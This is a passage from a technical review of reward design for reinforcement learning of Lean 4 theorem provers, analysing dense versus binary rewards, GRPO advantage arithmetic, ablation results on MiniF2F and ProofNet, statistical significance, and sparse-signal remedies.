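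In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren and colleagues use lemmas without changing the reward. They turn the lemmas from DeepSeek-V3's sketches into training theorems, each in two forms, one that assumes the earlier lemmas and one that doesn't. The prover attempts these theorems during expert iteration. A prover can therefore get a denser signal from easier theorems as well as from a denser reward.

*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* applies the lemma-based approach to Lean. It reports that reinforcement learning can train a model to decompose proofs, and that working through lemmas helps training get past plateaus because the model explores more varied attempts.

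### Bonuses for a better proof

The three bonuses that Ji and colleagues tested on accepted proofs enter the reward through one formula. A failed proof earns a fixed amount, and a verified proof earns

$$R = R_{\text{success}} + \lambda_1 T + \lambda_2 P + \lambda_3 S$$

where T is the tactic-count term, P the automation term, S the state-change term and each λ a weight. In the published tests, one weight was 1.0 at a time.

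The tactic-count term is simply the number of tactics in the proof. The automation term is the average "power" of those tactics, which comes from a fixed table. Commands such as `ring`, `simp` and `linarith`, which can do many small steps at once, have high values. The state-change term scores how far a tactic reduces the number of open goals:

$$S = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

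Here are the scores for the original proof of "p and q implies q and p" and the shorter one that ends in `exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`.

| | Four tactics | Two tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic count | 4 | 2 |
| State-change score of each tactic | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Average of those scores | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Sum of those scores | 1.5 | 1 |

Ji and colleagues don't state how they combine the tactics' scores into one number for a proof, which matters because averaging favours shorter proofs and summing favours longer ones.

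A more serious problem with the tactic-count term is that the printed formula gives longer proofs a higher reward, although Ji and colleagues explain that fewer tactics often indicate more streamlined reasoning. For example, if success is worth 1 and failure 0, and Lean accepts proofs with ten, four and two tactics in a group of four and rejects the fourth attempt, the rewards with the bonus are 11, 5, 3 and 0.

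| Attempt | Advantage, binary reward | Advantage, with tactic-count bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, ten tactics | +0.58 | +1.55 |
| Verified, four tactics | +0.58 | +0.06 |
| Verified, two tactics | +0.58 | −0.43 |
| Failed | −1.73 | −1.18 |

The bonus makes the shortest verified proof less likely. Reversing the sign would not fix the formula at a weight of 1.0, because the four-tactic proof would then earn 1 − 4 = −3, less than a failure earns. The code may have scaled the count in a way the formula omits.

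Even the number of steps in a proof is ambiguous. Ji and colleagues show Lean's record for a proof with three lines, `intro x`, `rw [h]` and `ring`. It has four entries because Lean lists the rewriting line once as a whole and once for the rewrite inside it.

Until the formula for the tactic-count bonus is clear, a developer can't tell from its small gain whether to encourage short proofs or long ones. The automation run is easier to interpret because it tests whether a prover improves when it favours powerful commands, though such commands already tend to produce accepted proofs and so earn the binary reward too.

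### Rewarding the proofs a model seldom writes

The binary reward also ignores how likely the model was to find a proof. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, argue that this matters because developers judge provers over many attempts. They assume that one round of training raises the probability of a correct proof by about a fifth, the point where GRPO's clipping stops rewarding further change. Over 512 attempts, this increase makes almost no difference for a theorem the model proves half the time, but it raises the chance of success from 63% to 70% for a theorem the model proves once in 512 attempts on average. To improve results over many attempts, a developer therefore has to make rare correct proofs more common.

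He et al. trained the supervised version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with ordinary GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model did clearly better than the supervised model when given 1 to 16 attempts, but worse when given a large number of attempts.

To find out why, they took the first 800 training theorems, ranked each group's attempts by their probability under the starting model, and checked which verified proofs had become more likely. Training usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones. GRPO's objective does not favor likelier proofs, so they suspect a side effect of the optimizer. A small artificial task with 128 possible actions showed the same bias.

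Their remedy reduces the reward for common proofs:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - 0.25 \cdot \frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

R_i is the binary reward, and the most probable attempt has rank 1. In a group of four, a verified proof gets a reward of 0.81 if it is the most probable attempt and 1 if it is the least probable. A failed proof gets 0 whatever its rank. If Lean accepts only the most and least probable attempts, their advantages are +0.78 and +1.19, whereas the binary reward would give each +1.

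A developer can also take several training steps on the same batch. The common proofs soon reach the clipping limit, so later steps work on the rare ones. Each extra pass adds about 70 seconds of updating per batch, and training became unstable at four passes.

The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each model solved within its 32 attempts. Each run went through the theorems only once, so the model had not trained on a theorem before attempting it. The KL penalty discourages drift from the reference model.

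| Reward | Passes per batch | KL penalty | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | none | 7,707 |
| Binary | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| Binary | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| Binary | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Favouring unlikely proofs | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Favouring unlikely proofs | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The best run solved 205 more theorems than ordinary GRPO, but it also had a stronger KL penalty and an extra pass. The two runs with two passes differ only in the reward, and their results differ by 57 theorems, or 0.6 percentage points. He and colleagues also ran a control with the stronger penalty and one pass. It stopped the decline at large N but did not substantially improve on the starting model, which suggests that the reward itself contributes to the gains. On the held-out theorems, the new reward improved results substantially at large N but reduced them slightly with one or two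 attempts.

The final test compared DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which Xin and colleagues had trained on a binary reward, with a model trained with the new reward and two passes on 11,000 harder theorems.

| Model | MiniF2F-test, pass@32 | MiniF2F-test, pass@128 | Held-out, pass@32 | Held-out, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 47.1 ± 0.6 | 49.2 ± 0.6 | 78.3 ± 0.9 | 83.1 ± 0.2 |
| Binary reward (Xin and colleagues) | 49.2 ± 0.6 | 51.2 ± 0.3 | 84.8 ± 0.9 | 87.5 ± 0.7 |
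| Favouring unlikely proofs | 48.8 ± 0.7 | 50.6 ± 0.5 | 84.3 ± 0.9 | 88.8 ± 0.9 |

The new reward has no advantage on MiniF2F-test, though He and colleagues had found results on that benchmark too inconsistent at their scale to use it for the earlier comparisons. On the held-out theorems, it is ahead only at pass@128, by 1.3 points, or between two and three theorems out of 200. The two models also learned from different theorems, so the table shows that the recipe is competitive, as they claim, but does not show what the reward added.

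### Keeping the second reward in its place

Developers have limited these terms by ending them early, by paying them only on verified proofs, or by giving them a small weight.

| Extra term | When it applies | Size, where success earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the plan (Ren and colleagues) | early training | not stated |
| Tactic count, automation, state change (Ji and colleagues) | verified proofs | weight 1.0 |
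| Correct format (Ji and colleagues) | any attempt | about 0.2 |
| Preference for unlikely proofs (He and colleagues) | verified proofs | up to 0.25 |

If the second reward ends early, the model trains on the verified-proof reward alone for the rest of the run, so it has time to unlearn any bad habits it picked up from the second reward. Any benefits may fade too. Ren and colleagues publish no training curve that would show whether proofs kept following their plans after the penalty ended.

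If only verified proofs receive the bonus, a model can't earn it without proving the theorem. But, as the tactic-count example showed, the bonus can still lower the probability of a correct proof. Let a be the smallest reward for any verified proof in a group and b the largest. As long as the share of verified proofs is below a/b, the group's mean reward is below a, so every verified proof has a positive advantage. For the reward of He and colleagues, a/b is about three quarters. For the tactic-count bonus with proofs of two to ten tactics, it is 3/11, or 27%. Ji and colleagues trained on theorems that their model proved in 12.5% to 50% of attempts, a range that extends above 27%.

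On easy theorems, training can make correct proofs less likely, although He et al. write that the verdict still determines the direction of each update. If Lean accepts 31 of 32 proofs and the failure ranks sixteenth, the mean reward is about 0.85. The twelve most probable verified proofs earn less than that, so training makes them less likely. He et al. may not mind, since they want the model to keep a variety of proofs, and they report that this variety fell at first and then recovered.

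Giving the second reward a small weight does not always keep its influence small, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four proofs in a group fail, and three of them earn 0.2 for correct formatting. Those three get advantages of +0.58 and the other gets −1.73. A format reward of 0.002 would give the same advantages, because the division cancels the weight whenever every proof in the group gets the same verdict. If one proof is verified, the weight works as intended. Rewards of 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 give advantages of +1.71, −0.43, −0.43 and −0.85, so the proof reward dominates.

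Two of the teams avoid this problem by filtering. Ji and colleagues train only on groups in which Lean accepts some proofs and rejects others. He and colleagues skip every sample whose advantage would be zero under the plain binary reward. Ren and colleagues mention no such filter, though they chose theorems that their model could sometimes prove. Without a filter, even a tiny consistency penalty would produce full-sized updates in any group where all 32 proofs failed. Liu and colleagues instead subtract the mean from their prefix reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a small term stays small.

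Filtering also has a drawback, because it removes the groups in which every proof fails, and a second reward could help most in those groups.

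## What the ablations show about pass rates

Kim and Yun, and Ji and colleagues, each trained a whole-proof prover several times, changing only the reward, and measured pass rates on MiniF2F-test. These are the most direct benchmark comparisons of dense and binary rewards for Lean. Scoring each tactic raised the pass rate by up to 1.4 points over the binary reward. Of the three bonuses for accepted proofs, one raised it by 0.8 points and the other two lowered it. Each of these changes amounts to a few theorems.

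### Tactic scores against the binary reward

Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean and the supervised DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with the binary reward alone and with tactic scores added. The table gives pass rates in percent with standard deviations, and its last column gives the difference as a number of theorems.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Attempts | Binary | Binary plus tactic scores | Gain in points | Gain in theorems |
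|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F-test | 32 | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F-test | 64 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet-test | 32 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet-test | 64 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F-test | 32 | 55.3 ± 0.4 | 56.3 ± 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F-test | 64 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 57.8 ± 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
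| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet-test | 32 | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet-test | 64 | 17.6 ± 0.8 | 18.5 ± 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The combined reward proves more theorems in seven of the eight comparisons and the same number in the eighth. This consistency is the paper's best evidence that tactic scores help, because no single gain is larger than three theorems.

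Kim and Yun report that reinforcement learning with tactic scores raised STP-Lean's pass@64 on MiniF2F-test by 2.5 points over the same model before reinforcement learning. Training with binary rewards raised it by 1.2 points, so the tactic scores added 1.3.

Doubling the attempts from 32 to 64 helped at least as much as switching from the binary to the combined reward. It raised the MiniF2F-test pass rate by 2.2 points for STP-Lean trained with the binary reward and by 2.1 points for the DeepSeek model trained the same way. With 64 attempts, the binary STP-Lean scores 57.9%, slightly more than the 57.1% that the combined version scores with 32.

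The binary runs were also weak baselines. They changed the starting models' scores by −0.2 to +1.2 points on MiniF2F-test and by −0.1 to +0.2 points on ProofNet-test. Most of the other teams that trained with a binary reward gained four to eight theorems on MiniF2F-test at pass@32. Those teams used larger groups, and several picked theorems that their model could sometimes prove. Kim and Yun did neither, and they used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Their results show that tactic scores help in this setup, but a binary run with larger groups and better-chosen theorems might have closed the gap.

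### Tactic scores without the binary reward

Kim and Yun also trained both models on the tactic scores alone. The table gives pass@64 in percent.

| Starting model and benchmark | Before training | Binary only | Tactic scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F-test | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet-test | 19.1 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F-test | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
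| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet-test | 17.7 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

For STP-Lean, tactic scores alone did worse than the binary reward on both benchmarks, by two to three theorems. For the DeepSeek model, they did about as well as the binary reward, and they matched the combined reward on MiniF2F-test. The order for STP-Lean reversed at pass@32 on ProofNet-test, where tactic scores alone reached 18.3% and the binary reward reached 17.4%.

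Kim and Yun attribute the tactic-only run's weaker results to the lack of a global objective, which the binary reward supplies. That explanation is incomplete, because a tactic scores 1 only if Lean accepts the whole proof, so the tactic score already reflects whether the proof succeeded. The tactic-only run differs mainly in applying the signal only to the first token of each tactic, which leaves the rest of the proof neither reinforced nor discouraged.

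### The other versions of the dense reward

Kim and Yun trained eight altered versions of the scheme to find out which parts mattered. These versions are also dense rewards, so comparing them with the binary run shows how much the gain depends on the exact design. All figures in the table are for STP-Lean.

| Benchmark and attempts | Binary | Full scheme | Equal penalties | Average of the 8 altered versions | Altered versions above binary |
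|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F-test, 32 | 55.7 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 7 |
| MiniF2F-test, 64 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 3 |
| ProofNet-test, 32 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 17.6 | 17.7 | 6 |
| ProofNet-test, 64 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 18.3 | 0 |

At pass@32, most of the eight dense versions beat the binary reward. At pass@64, they match it on average on MiniF2F-test and average 0.7 points below it on ProofNet-test, where none of them beat it. These averages probably understate how well a good dense reward can do, since several versions remove a part that Kim and Yun expected to help.

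The drop between 32 and 64 attempts resembles what Gao and colleagues found: step scores helped with single attempts but made little difference at pass@16. Tactic scores may mainly make a model more reliable on theorems it could already prove. If so, their value depends on how many attempts a developer can run on each theorem.

The version with equal penalties, which doesn't use Lean's feedback on individual tactics, beat the binary reward on MiniF2F-test by 2.0 points at pass@32 and 0.8 at pass@64, an average of 1.4. The full scheme's gains were 1.4 and 1.3, almost the same average. The 2.0-point gain, about five theorems, is the largest over the binary reward on that benchmark. So the gain there doesn't seem to depend on grading the tactics of a failed proof, and the evidence for grading them is the full scheme's two-theorem lead on ProofNet-test.

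### Bonuses for accepted proofs

Ji and colleagues tested their three bonuses on Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, one at a time.

| Reward | MiniF2F-test, pass@32 | Change in theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 68.4% | |
| Plus tactic count | 69.2% | +2 |
| Plus automation level | 68.0% | −1 |
| Plus reduction in open goals | 67.2% | −3 |

None of the bonuses changed the score by more than three theorems out of 244. The tactic-count bonus raised it from 68.4% to 69.2%, the same gain Ji and colleagues got by letting the model trained on the plain reward use three correction rounds instead of one.

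The 68.4% includes one correction round, which adds nine theorems. Ji and colleagues give no scores without that round for the models trained with bonuses. A bonus could have made the first proofs better and the corrections worse, or the reverse, and the final score would not show it. For example, the goal-reduction bonus might have lowered the score by three theorems only by making the corrections worse.

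### Could the differences be chance?

Neither paper lists which theorems each version proved, so the overlap between two versions is unknown. To see how strong the evidence from a gain of three theorems might be, suppose the model trained on the dense reward proves ten theorems that the binary model misses, and misses seven that the binary model proves. Only these 17 theorems help to distinguish the two models.

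A sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two models are equally good, so that each of the 17 theorems is as likely to favour one as the other:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=10}^{17}\binom{17}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{17} = \frac{2 \times 41{,}226}{131{,}072} \approx 0.63$$

If two equally good models disagreed on 17 theorems, the numbers of theorems they proved would differ by three or more about 63% of the time. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5%.

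Other splits of wins and losses don't make the result significant either. If the dense model won three theorems and lost none, p would be 0.25. With no losses, it would need six wins to bring p below 0.05. With seven losses, it would need 18 wins, a net gain of 11 theorems or 4.5 points. The tactic-count bonus of Ji and colleagues gained two theorems, and even two wins and no losses would give p = 0.5.

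MiniF2F-test is too small to reliably detect a 1.2-point gain in pass rate. If two models kept getting different results on 7% of theorems, a developer would need about 3,600 theorems for an 80% chance of getting p below 0.05 with a net gain of that size. The Isabelle test set that Dong and colleagues used has about 4,300 theorems, which would be enough.

The sign test treats each model as if it had been evaluated once. Kim and Yun average several evaluations, which removes some of the luck in sampling proofs. At pass@64 on MiniF2F-test, the two versions of STP-Lean differ by 1.3 points, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. That gap is probably a real difference between the two trained models on those 244 theorems. It is less clear whether the reward caused it, because a second training run with the same reward would give a somewhat different model.

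#### What the standard deviations cover

Kim and Yun say that the figures after "±" are standard deviations, but they don't say what they repeated. Nearly all their averages correspond to a whole number of thirds of a theorem (57.1% of 244 is 139⅓), which suggests three repeats for each model. They describe results from "the final checkpoint" and a training time of 21 to 23 hours, which suggests that they evaluated a single trained model repeatedly.

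The standard deviations give some reason to think the reported pass rates include several training runs. They average about 0.55 points for the models trained with the binary or the combined reward, and about 0.35 for the models without that training. Repeated training runs would explain the extra spread, but so would the imprecision of a standard deviation computed from three numbers. The case for the reward is much stronger if the pass rates do include several training runs.

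Ji and colleagues give no standard deviations for their own models. They quote a standard deviation of 0.5 points for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B at pass@32, more than half the gain from their tactic-count bonus.

Small details of an evaluation can also change a score. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that benchmarks of mathematical reasoning are highly sensitive to random seeds, decoding settings, prompt formatting and even hardware. Published prover scores vary in a similar way. For DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 after reinforcement learning, Ji and colleagues quote a pass@32 score of 50.0% on MiniF2F-test, He and colleagues measured 49.2%, and Kim and Yun, who had it write proofs without reasoning in words, measured 48.0%. This two-point spread is wider than any gain in the table of tactic scores. Kim and Yun avoid most of this problem because they re-evaluated all their whole-proof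 models under the same settings.

#### Choosing a design on the test set

Kim and Yun report results for the altered versions of their scheme, the different penalties and the different Lean time limits, all on MiniF2F-test and ProofNet-test. They mention no separate validation set and don't explain how they chose the final design, so part of its lead may come from picking a version that happened to score well on these benchmarks.

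If nine versions are equally good and their scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best of the nine will on average score about 1.2 points above the true level. That is most of the gain that Kim and Yun report on MiniF2F-test.

Kim and Yun tried the alternative designs only on STP-Lean and then used the same penalties for both models, so the DeepSeek model's results should be much less affected by luck in the choice of design. On that model, the average gain over binary rewards was 0.7 points on MiniF2F-test, compared with 1.35 points for STP-Lean, and 0.85 points on ProofNet-test. The gain was positive in all four comparisons.

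Those four comparisons come from one binary run and one combined run, since the same two models were tested on both benchmarks at both budgets. If the same holds for STP-Lean, the eight comparisons in the main table rest on only two pairs of models. Two pairs could favor the same reward by chance, so seven wins out of eight is weaker evidence than it appears.

Ji and colleagues also tested their bonuses on MiniF2F-test. The tactic-count bonus scored higher than the plain reward, but they kept the plain reward for their final system, so their main reported score was not inflated by choosing the reward that did best on the test set.

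### Why the two results can't be combined

The two experiments have little in common beyond the size of the model and the version of Lean, which was 4.9.0 in both.

| | Kim and Yun | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B |
| Score before training (pass@32) | 55.9% and 54.9% | 63.1% |
| Training theorems | 10,000, drawn at random | 3,800, each proved in 1/8 to 1/2 of attempts |
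| Proofs per theorem | 4 | 24 |
| Algorithm | GRPO | DAPO |
| Reasoning in words | none | long |
| Maximum length | 1,024 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
| Correction after Lean's feedback | none | one round |
| What the dense reward grades | tactics, including those in failed proofs | accepted proofs only |

GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer first, so a token in a long answer counts for less. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, gives every token equal weight. Training collapsed when Ji and colleagues tried GRPO's averaging, and they attribute the collapse to large differences in answer length. Kim and Yun had no such problem with proofs of at most 1,024 tokens, though they also used one of DAPO's clipping limits.

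The studies differ in so many ways that a reader can't attribute Kim and Yun's better result to their reward. Their tactic scores might also fail on a model that reasons at length, and Ji and colleagues' bonuses might work on a model that doesn't.

The two results are also compatible, because the teams tested different ideas. Credit within failed proofs could help a little even if preferring some accepted proofs to others doesn't help.

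The reward also had a small effect compared with other choices. Before any of this training, the Kimina model was 7.2 points ahead of STP-Lean, or about 18 theorems. One correction round added nine theorems, while tactic scores added three at best. A developer with a 7-billion-parameter prover and limited time would probably gain more from a stronger starting model or a correction loop than from a new reward.

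### How far the frontier has moved

The final models in these experiments prove between 56% and 69% of MiniF2F-test at pass@32. Kripner and Straka cite 99.6% for Seed-Prover, which leaves one of the 244 theorems unproved, so MiniF2F can no longer measure an improvement of three theorems in a system that strong. In a chat archived by the Lean community (2026), one participant proposed comparing the different ways AI systems solve a problem, and judged most of MiniF2F "probably too easy" for that.

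PutnamBench, which was meant to be much harder, has 672 problems from the Putnam Competition, a university mathematics contest whose median score is typically zero. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system had solved all 672 by August 25, 2026. This is the company's own account, although it submitted the proofs to the benchmark's developers for verification. Aleph found 28 problems whose Lean statement did not match the English one, and the developers accepted all 28 corrections. A few months earlier, when Aleph had solved 99.4% of the problems, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* page listed Seed-Prover 1.5 at 86% and Hilbert at 69%.

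The starting models in the ablations are far below this level. In a table for September 2025, Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench* lists 10 solved problems for the Kimina model with 192 attempts per problem and 8 for STP with 3,200, both between 1% and 2% of the benchmark. Hilbert solved 462 with Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88 with gpt-oss-120b instead.

The budgets also differ widely. Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, at an average cost of about $74, and up to 37,061 times on a single problem, while a model evaluated at pass@64 calls it 64 times. Pass@k has no obvious meaning for a system that keeps checking and revising its work, and another participant in the Lean community chat asked what it now means on PutnamBench.

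Developers are already moving to harder problems. A leaderboard on Lean's website ranks provers on difficult formalization problems. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover led it in early September 2026, with 264 problems solved.

### What the small models imply for stronger ones

A gain of one point on a 7-billion-parameter model could shrink or grow in a stronger prover, and there are reasons to expect either.

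The gain could shrink in a strong system, which has other ways to deal with a bad tactic. A system that can read Lean's error and try again thousands of times has less need to avoid errors. Ji and colleagues' correction round already recovered three times as many theorems as Kim and Yun gained from tactic scores.

However, stronger systems write much longer proofs, and one verdict on a long proof gives little information about its parts. Aleph's proofs average 924 lines. If each line had an independent 99% chance of being correct, a 924-line proof would succeed about once in 11,000 attempts, and a model trained on whole proofs would almost never receive a reward. But Logical Intelligence also reports an average of 18 lemmas and theorems per proof, or about 51 lines each, and a 51-line proof would succeed 60% of the time under the same assumption. A binary reward for each lemma might therefore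 be dense enough without scoring individual tactics.

The ablations don't show which of these possibilities is right, since neither team compared rewards on a strong prover. The nearest evidence is Ji and colleagues' comparison of two starting models. Their training with a correction round raised the number of MiniF2F-test theorems proved at pass@32 by 13 for the Kimina model and by between two and three for the stronger DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B.

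Ji and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is a shortage of useful theorems. Their filter on pass rates left 3,800 theorems for the Kimina model and 1,700 for the stronger one. As a prover improves, it solves more of the available theorems on every attempt, and the rest tend to be so hard that it never solves them. It can't learn from a binary reward in either case. If denser rewards have an advantage with strong provers, it should appear on the theorems that a model never solves, but Ji and colleagues excluded those theorems from training.

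## What the ablations show about sparse signals and training stability

A binary reward teaches the model nothing when all G proofs in a group fail, because every advantage is then zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail is

$$(1-p)^G$$

This chance depends heavily on group size, which was 4 for Kim and Yun, 24 for Ji and colleagues, and 32 for Ren and colleagues.

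| Chance that one attempt succeeds | All fail, G = 4 | All fail, G = 24 | All fail, G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 79% | 72% |
| 12.5% (1 in 8) | 59% | 4% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If every proof succeeds, the advantages are also zero. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group contains both successes and failures as 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. This chance is highest at p = 1/2 and close to Gp when p is small. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats groups without a success as the more important case, because they arise when the model has not yet produced anything for the reward to reinforce.

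### How many groups are wasted in practice

Estimating the waste from the average pass rate gives too low a figure, because theorems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always proves a quarter of its training theorems and never proves the rest. Its average pass rate is 25%. If every theorem had that pass rate, four attempts at one theorem would all succeed or all fail only 32% of the time, but in this example they always do.

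Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured something close to this while training a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In a run with groups of four answers, 69% of 800 groups were uniform, with all four answers wrong in 55% of the groups and all four right in 14.5%. After 200 training steps, averaged over seven runs, accuracy had risen only from 25.5% to 28.4%. With groups of eight it reached 81.7%. The number of steps was the same, so the larger groups also gave the model more answers to train on, which may explain some of the improvement.

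*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every answer fails and a model's relative performance during GRPO training. These failures probably slow learning, but the correlation can't show by how much, because weaker models fail on more problems anyway.

Neither experiment involved Lean. Kim and Yun don't report how many of their groups were uniform. They drew their theorems at random from a dataset of proofs produced by STP, the self-play method behind one of their two starting models. The theorems are therefore presumably provable, but Kim and Yun didn't check how often the models could prove them.

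### Choosing or making theorems the model can prove

Developers who keep the binary reward usually deal with sparsity by changing which theorems they train on. Ji and colleagues had their fine-tuned model attempt each theorem eight times and kept the theorems it proved in one to four of those attempts. If the true pass rate on a theorem is 1 in 8, a group of 24 attempts has only a 4% chance of containing no proof.

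The filter is less exact than that figure suggests, because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a theorem's pass rate. A theorem with a true pass rate of 2% has a 15% chance of being proved at least once in eight attempts, which is enough to pass the filter. All 24 attempts in a training group would then fail 62% of the time. Ji and colleagues also drop uniform groups during training, so these failed groups use computation without affecting the update.

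The filter also leaves fewer theorems as the model improves. In the training records for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the share of theorems that the model proved in every attempt kept rising. Because few Olympiad-level theorems exist, Ji and colleagues suggest recovering those the model never proves by putting hints in the prompt, such as planned lemmas or part of a proof, and letting the model write the rest.

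Ren and colleagues similarly report that formalizing existing mathematics gives varied theorems, but most attempts to prove them fail and so earn no positive reward. For reinforcement learning, they therefore selected theorems that were "sufficiently challenging yet solvable" for the fine-tuned model. The lemmas they took from DeepSeek-V3's proof sketches also reduce reward sparsity.

Suppose a theorem needs four lemmas, and the model proves each one half the time. If the attempts are independent, it proves the whole theorem 1 time in 16, and all four attempts in a group fail 77% of the time. If the four attempts are at a single lemma instead, they all fail 6% of the time. Attempting the lemmas separately therefore produces far more successes, even though the reward is still 1 or 0.

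STP generates new theorems instead of dividing existing ones. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) attribute provers' plateau in ordinary training to a scarcity of correct proofs, which they equate with sparse rewards. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), STP trains the model to propose theorems that the current prover can barely prove. The conjectures should become harder as the prover improves.

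*LeanConjecturer* (2025) describes two stability problems with this remedy. The conjectures tend to cluster on a few topics even when the starting statements are diverse, and the constantly changing training data can make training unstable. Barely provable conjectures are also a poor target for small groups. A conjecture that the prover proves once in 16 attempts leaves a group of four attempts without a success as often as the four-lemma theorem does.

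All three remedies are alternatives to a denser reward. They raise the number of informative groups while leaving the reward as reliable as Lean's final check, and they don't need a rule for partial credit, which could be wrong or exploitable. But they depend on a supply of suitable theorems, whereas a denser reward can in principle provide a signal on a theorem that has no easier version. None of these teams compared the two approaches on the same model with the same amount of computation.

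### What a denser reward can add to a failed group

A denser reward can help most in Kim and Yun's small, unfiltered groups, because the tactic scores are the only signal when Lean rejects all four proofs. At a pass rate of 1 in 8, Lean rejects all four in 59% of groups. With the group size and filter of Ji and colleagues, every proof should fail in about 4% of groups or fewer, apart from theorems that passed the filter by luck. The gain that Kim and Yun found could therefore shrink in a larger group.

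Larger groups cover fewer theorems for the same number of proofs, though. Sampling 40,000 proofs covers 10,000 theorems in groups of four but only 1,250 in groups of 32. At a pass rate of 1 in 8, either plan yields about 5,000 verified proofs on average, and nearly all of them fall in groups that also contain failed proofs, where the model can learn from them. Small groups therefore waste few successes, but they do waste information in failed proofs, which a dense reward uses.

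A reward can also give a signal in failed groups without grading the steps. Nie and colleagues replaced the group's average with a fixed reference, so that a right answer always gets an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1:

$$A_i = 2r_i - 1$$

Every run used a binary reward. If all four answers in a group are wrong, training with the fixed reference makes all four less likely, which frees probability for other answers, including correct ones. With groups of four, accuracy was 73.8% with the fixed reference and 28.4% with the standard advantage. With groups of eight, it was 85.8% and 81.7%.

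When all four proofs fail, the equal-penalty version of Kim and Yun's scheme gives the first token of every tactic an advantage of −0.10, whatever Lean reported about that tactic. On MiniF2F-test it did about as well as the full scheme, so part of the gain over the ordinary binary reward may come from having any signal at all in failed groups. A binary run with a fixed reference would test this, but Kim and Yun did not include one.

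A fixed penalty also gives the model hardly any useful direction on theorems it almost never proves. In Nie and colleagues' analysis, the average update from failed groups is proportional to the gradient of the success rate p, which is close to zero for such theorems. Their method improved accuracy by 11.9 points with one attempt per problem but by only 2.2 points with 100 attempts. They conclude that it mostly makes solutions the model could already produce easier to find.

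An update made up mostly of penalties may also cause problems. *HPO* (2026) points out that when successes are rare, most answers fall below the group's average, so negative advantages far outnumber positive ones. It therefore shrinks the negative updates and leaves the positive ones unchanged. Nie and colleagues and Kim and Yun both move in the opposite direction by penalizing every proof in a failed group. Kim and Yun's penalties in these groups are small and fall on only one token per tactic, which may limit the harm.

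### The training curves for tactic scores

Kim and Yun plotted four quantities during training for the binary reward, the tactic scores alone and the two combined. Their description of the curves is qualitative:

| Quantity | Binary only | Tactic scores only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | rises gradually, levels off fairly low | converges too early | rises quickly, ends higher |
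| Tactic score | not described | levels off | keeps rising steadily |
| Entropy | higher than combined | higher than combined | lowest |
| Proof length | stable | stable | stable |

They explain the early plateau of the tactic-only run in the same way as its pass rates, by the lack of a global objective.

The first two rows are not independent evidence, because tactics score above zero only in accepted proofs. A model that proves more theorems will therefore raise its average tactic score even if the tactics in its failed proofs don't improve. Plotting the share of valid tactics in failed proofs would show whether the model was also learning to avoid errors.

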